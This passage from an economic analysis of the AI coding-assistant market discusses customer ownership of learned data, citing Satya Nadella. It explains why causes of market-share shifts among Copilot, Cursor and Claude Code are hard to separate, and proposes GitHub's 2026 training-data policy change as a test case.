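It also matters who owns the memory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July 2026 that each firm needs "their own learning machine" and should treat models as an input. He also predicted that customers will increasingly choose suppliers that can prove they don't exploit company knowledge for themselves (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Microsoft sells software for doing this, so the prediction is partly a sales pitch. But if customers keep the notes, corrections and test cases in their own systems, they can take them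 to the next supplier, and the learning will protect their position instead of the supplier's.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Early leaders in coding assistants lost much of their share within about four years. It is usually hard to tell why, because several things changed each time the lead changed. When Claude Code took off, Anthropic had a new model, a new kind of product and a new source of training data, and the market was growing almost eightfold in a year. The firms that lost share also differed in how much they had learned from their users, from almost nothing at Copilot to a great deal at Cursor. A single industry also has only two or three changes of leader, which is too few to average out chance events.

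A sudden change in one firm's data supply would be more revealing. GitHub provided one in April 2026, when it began training by default on individual customers' use of Copilot but not on that of business accounts. If those data are valuable, Copilot should have improved faster afterwards, and more on the small projects typical of individuals than on the old, sprawling codebases of large companies. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that use of credits for GitHub's agent features has more than doubled, but this doesn't show that the data helped, because customers could be responding to new features or better models. To test the effect of the data, GitHub would have to publish acceptance rates on both kinds of project for the same model trained with and without them.
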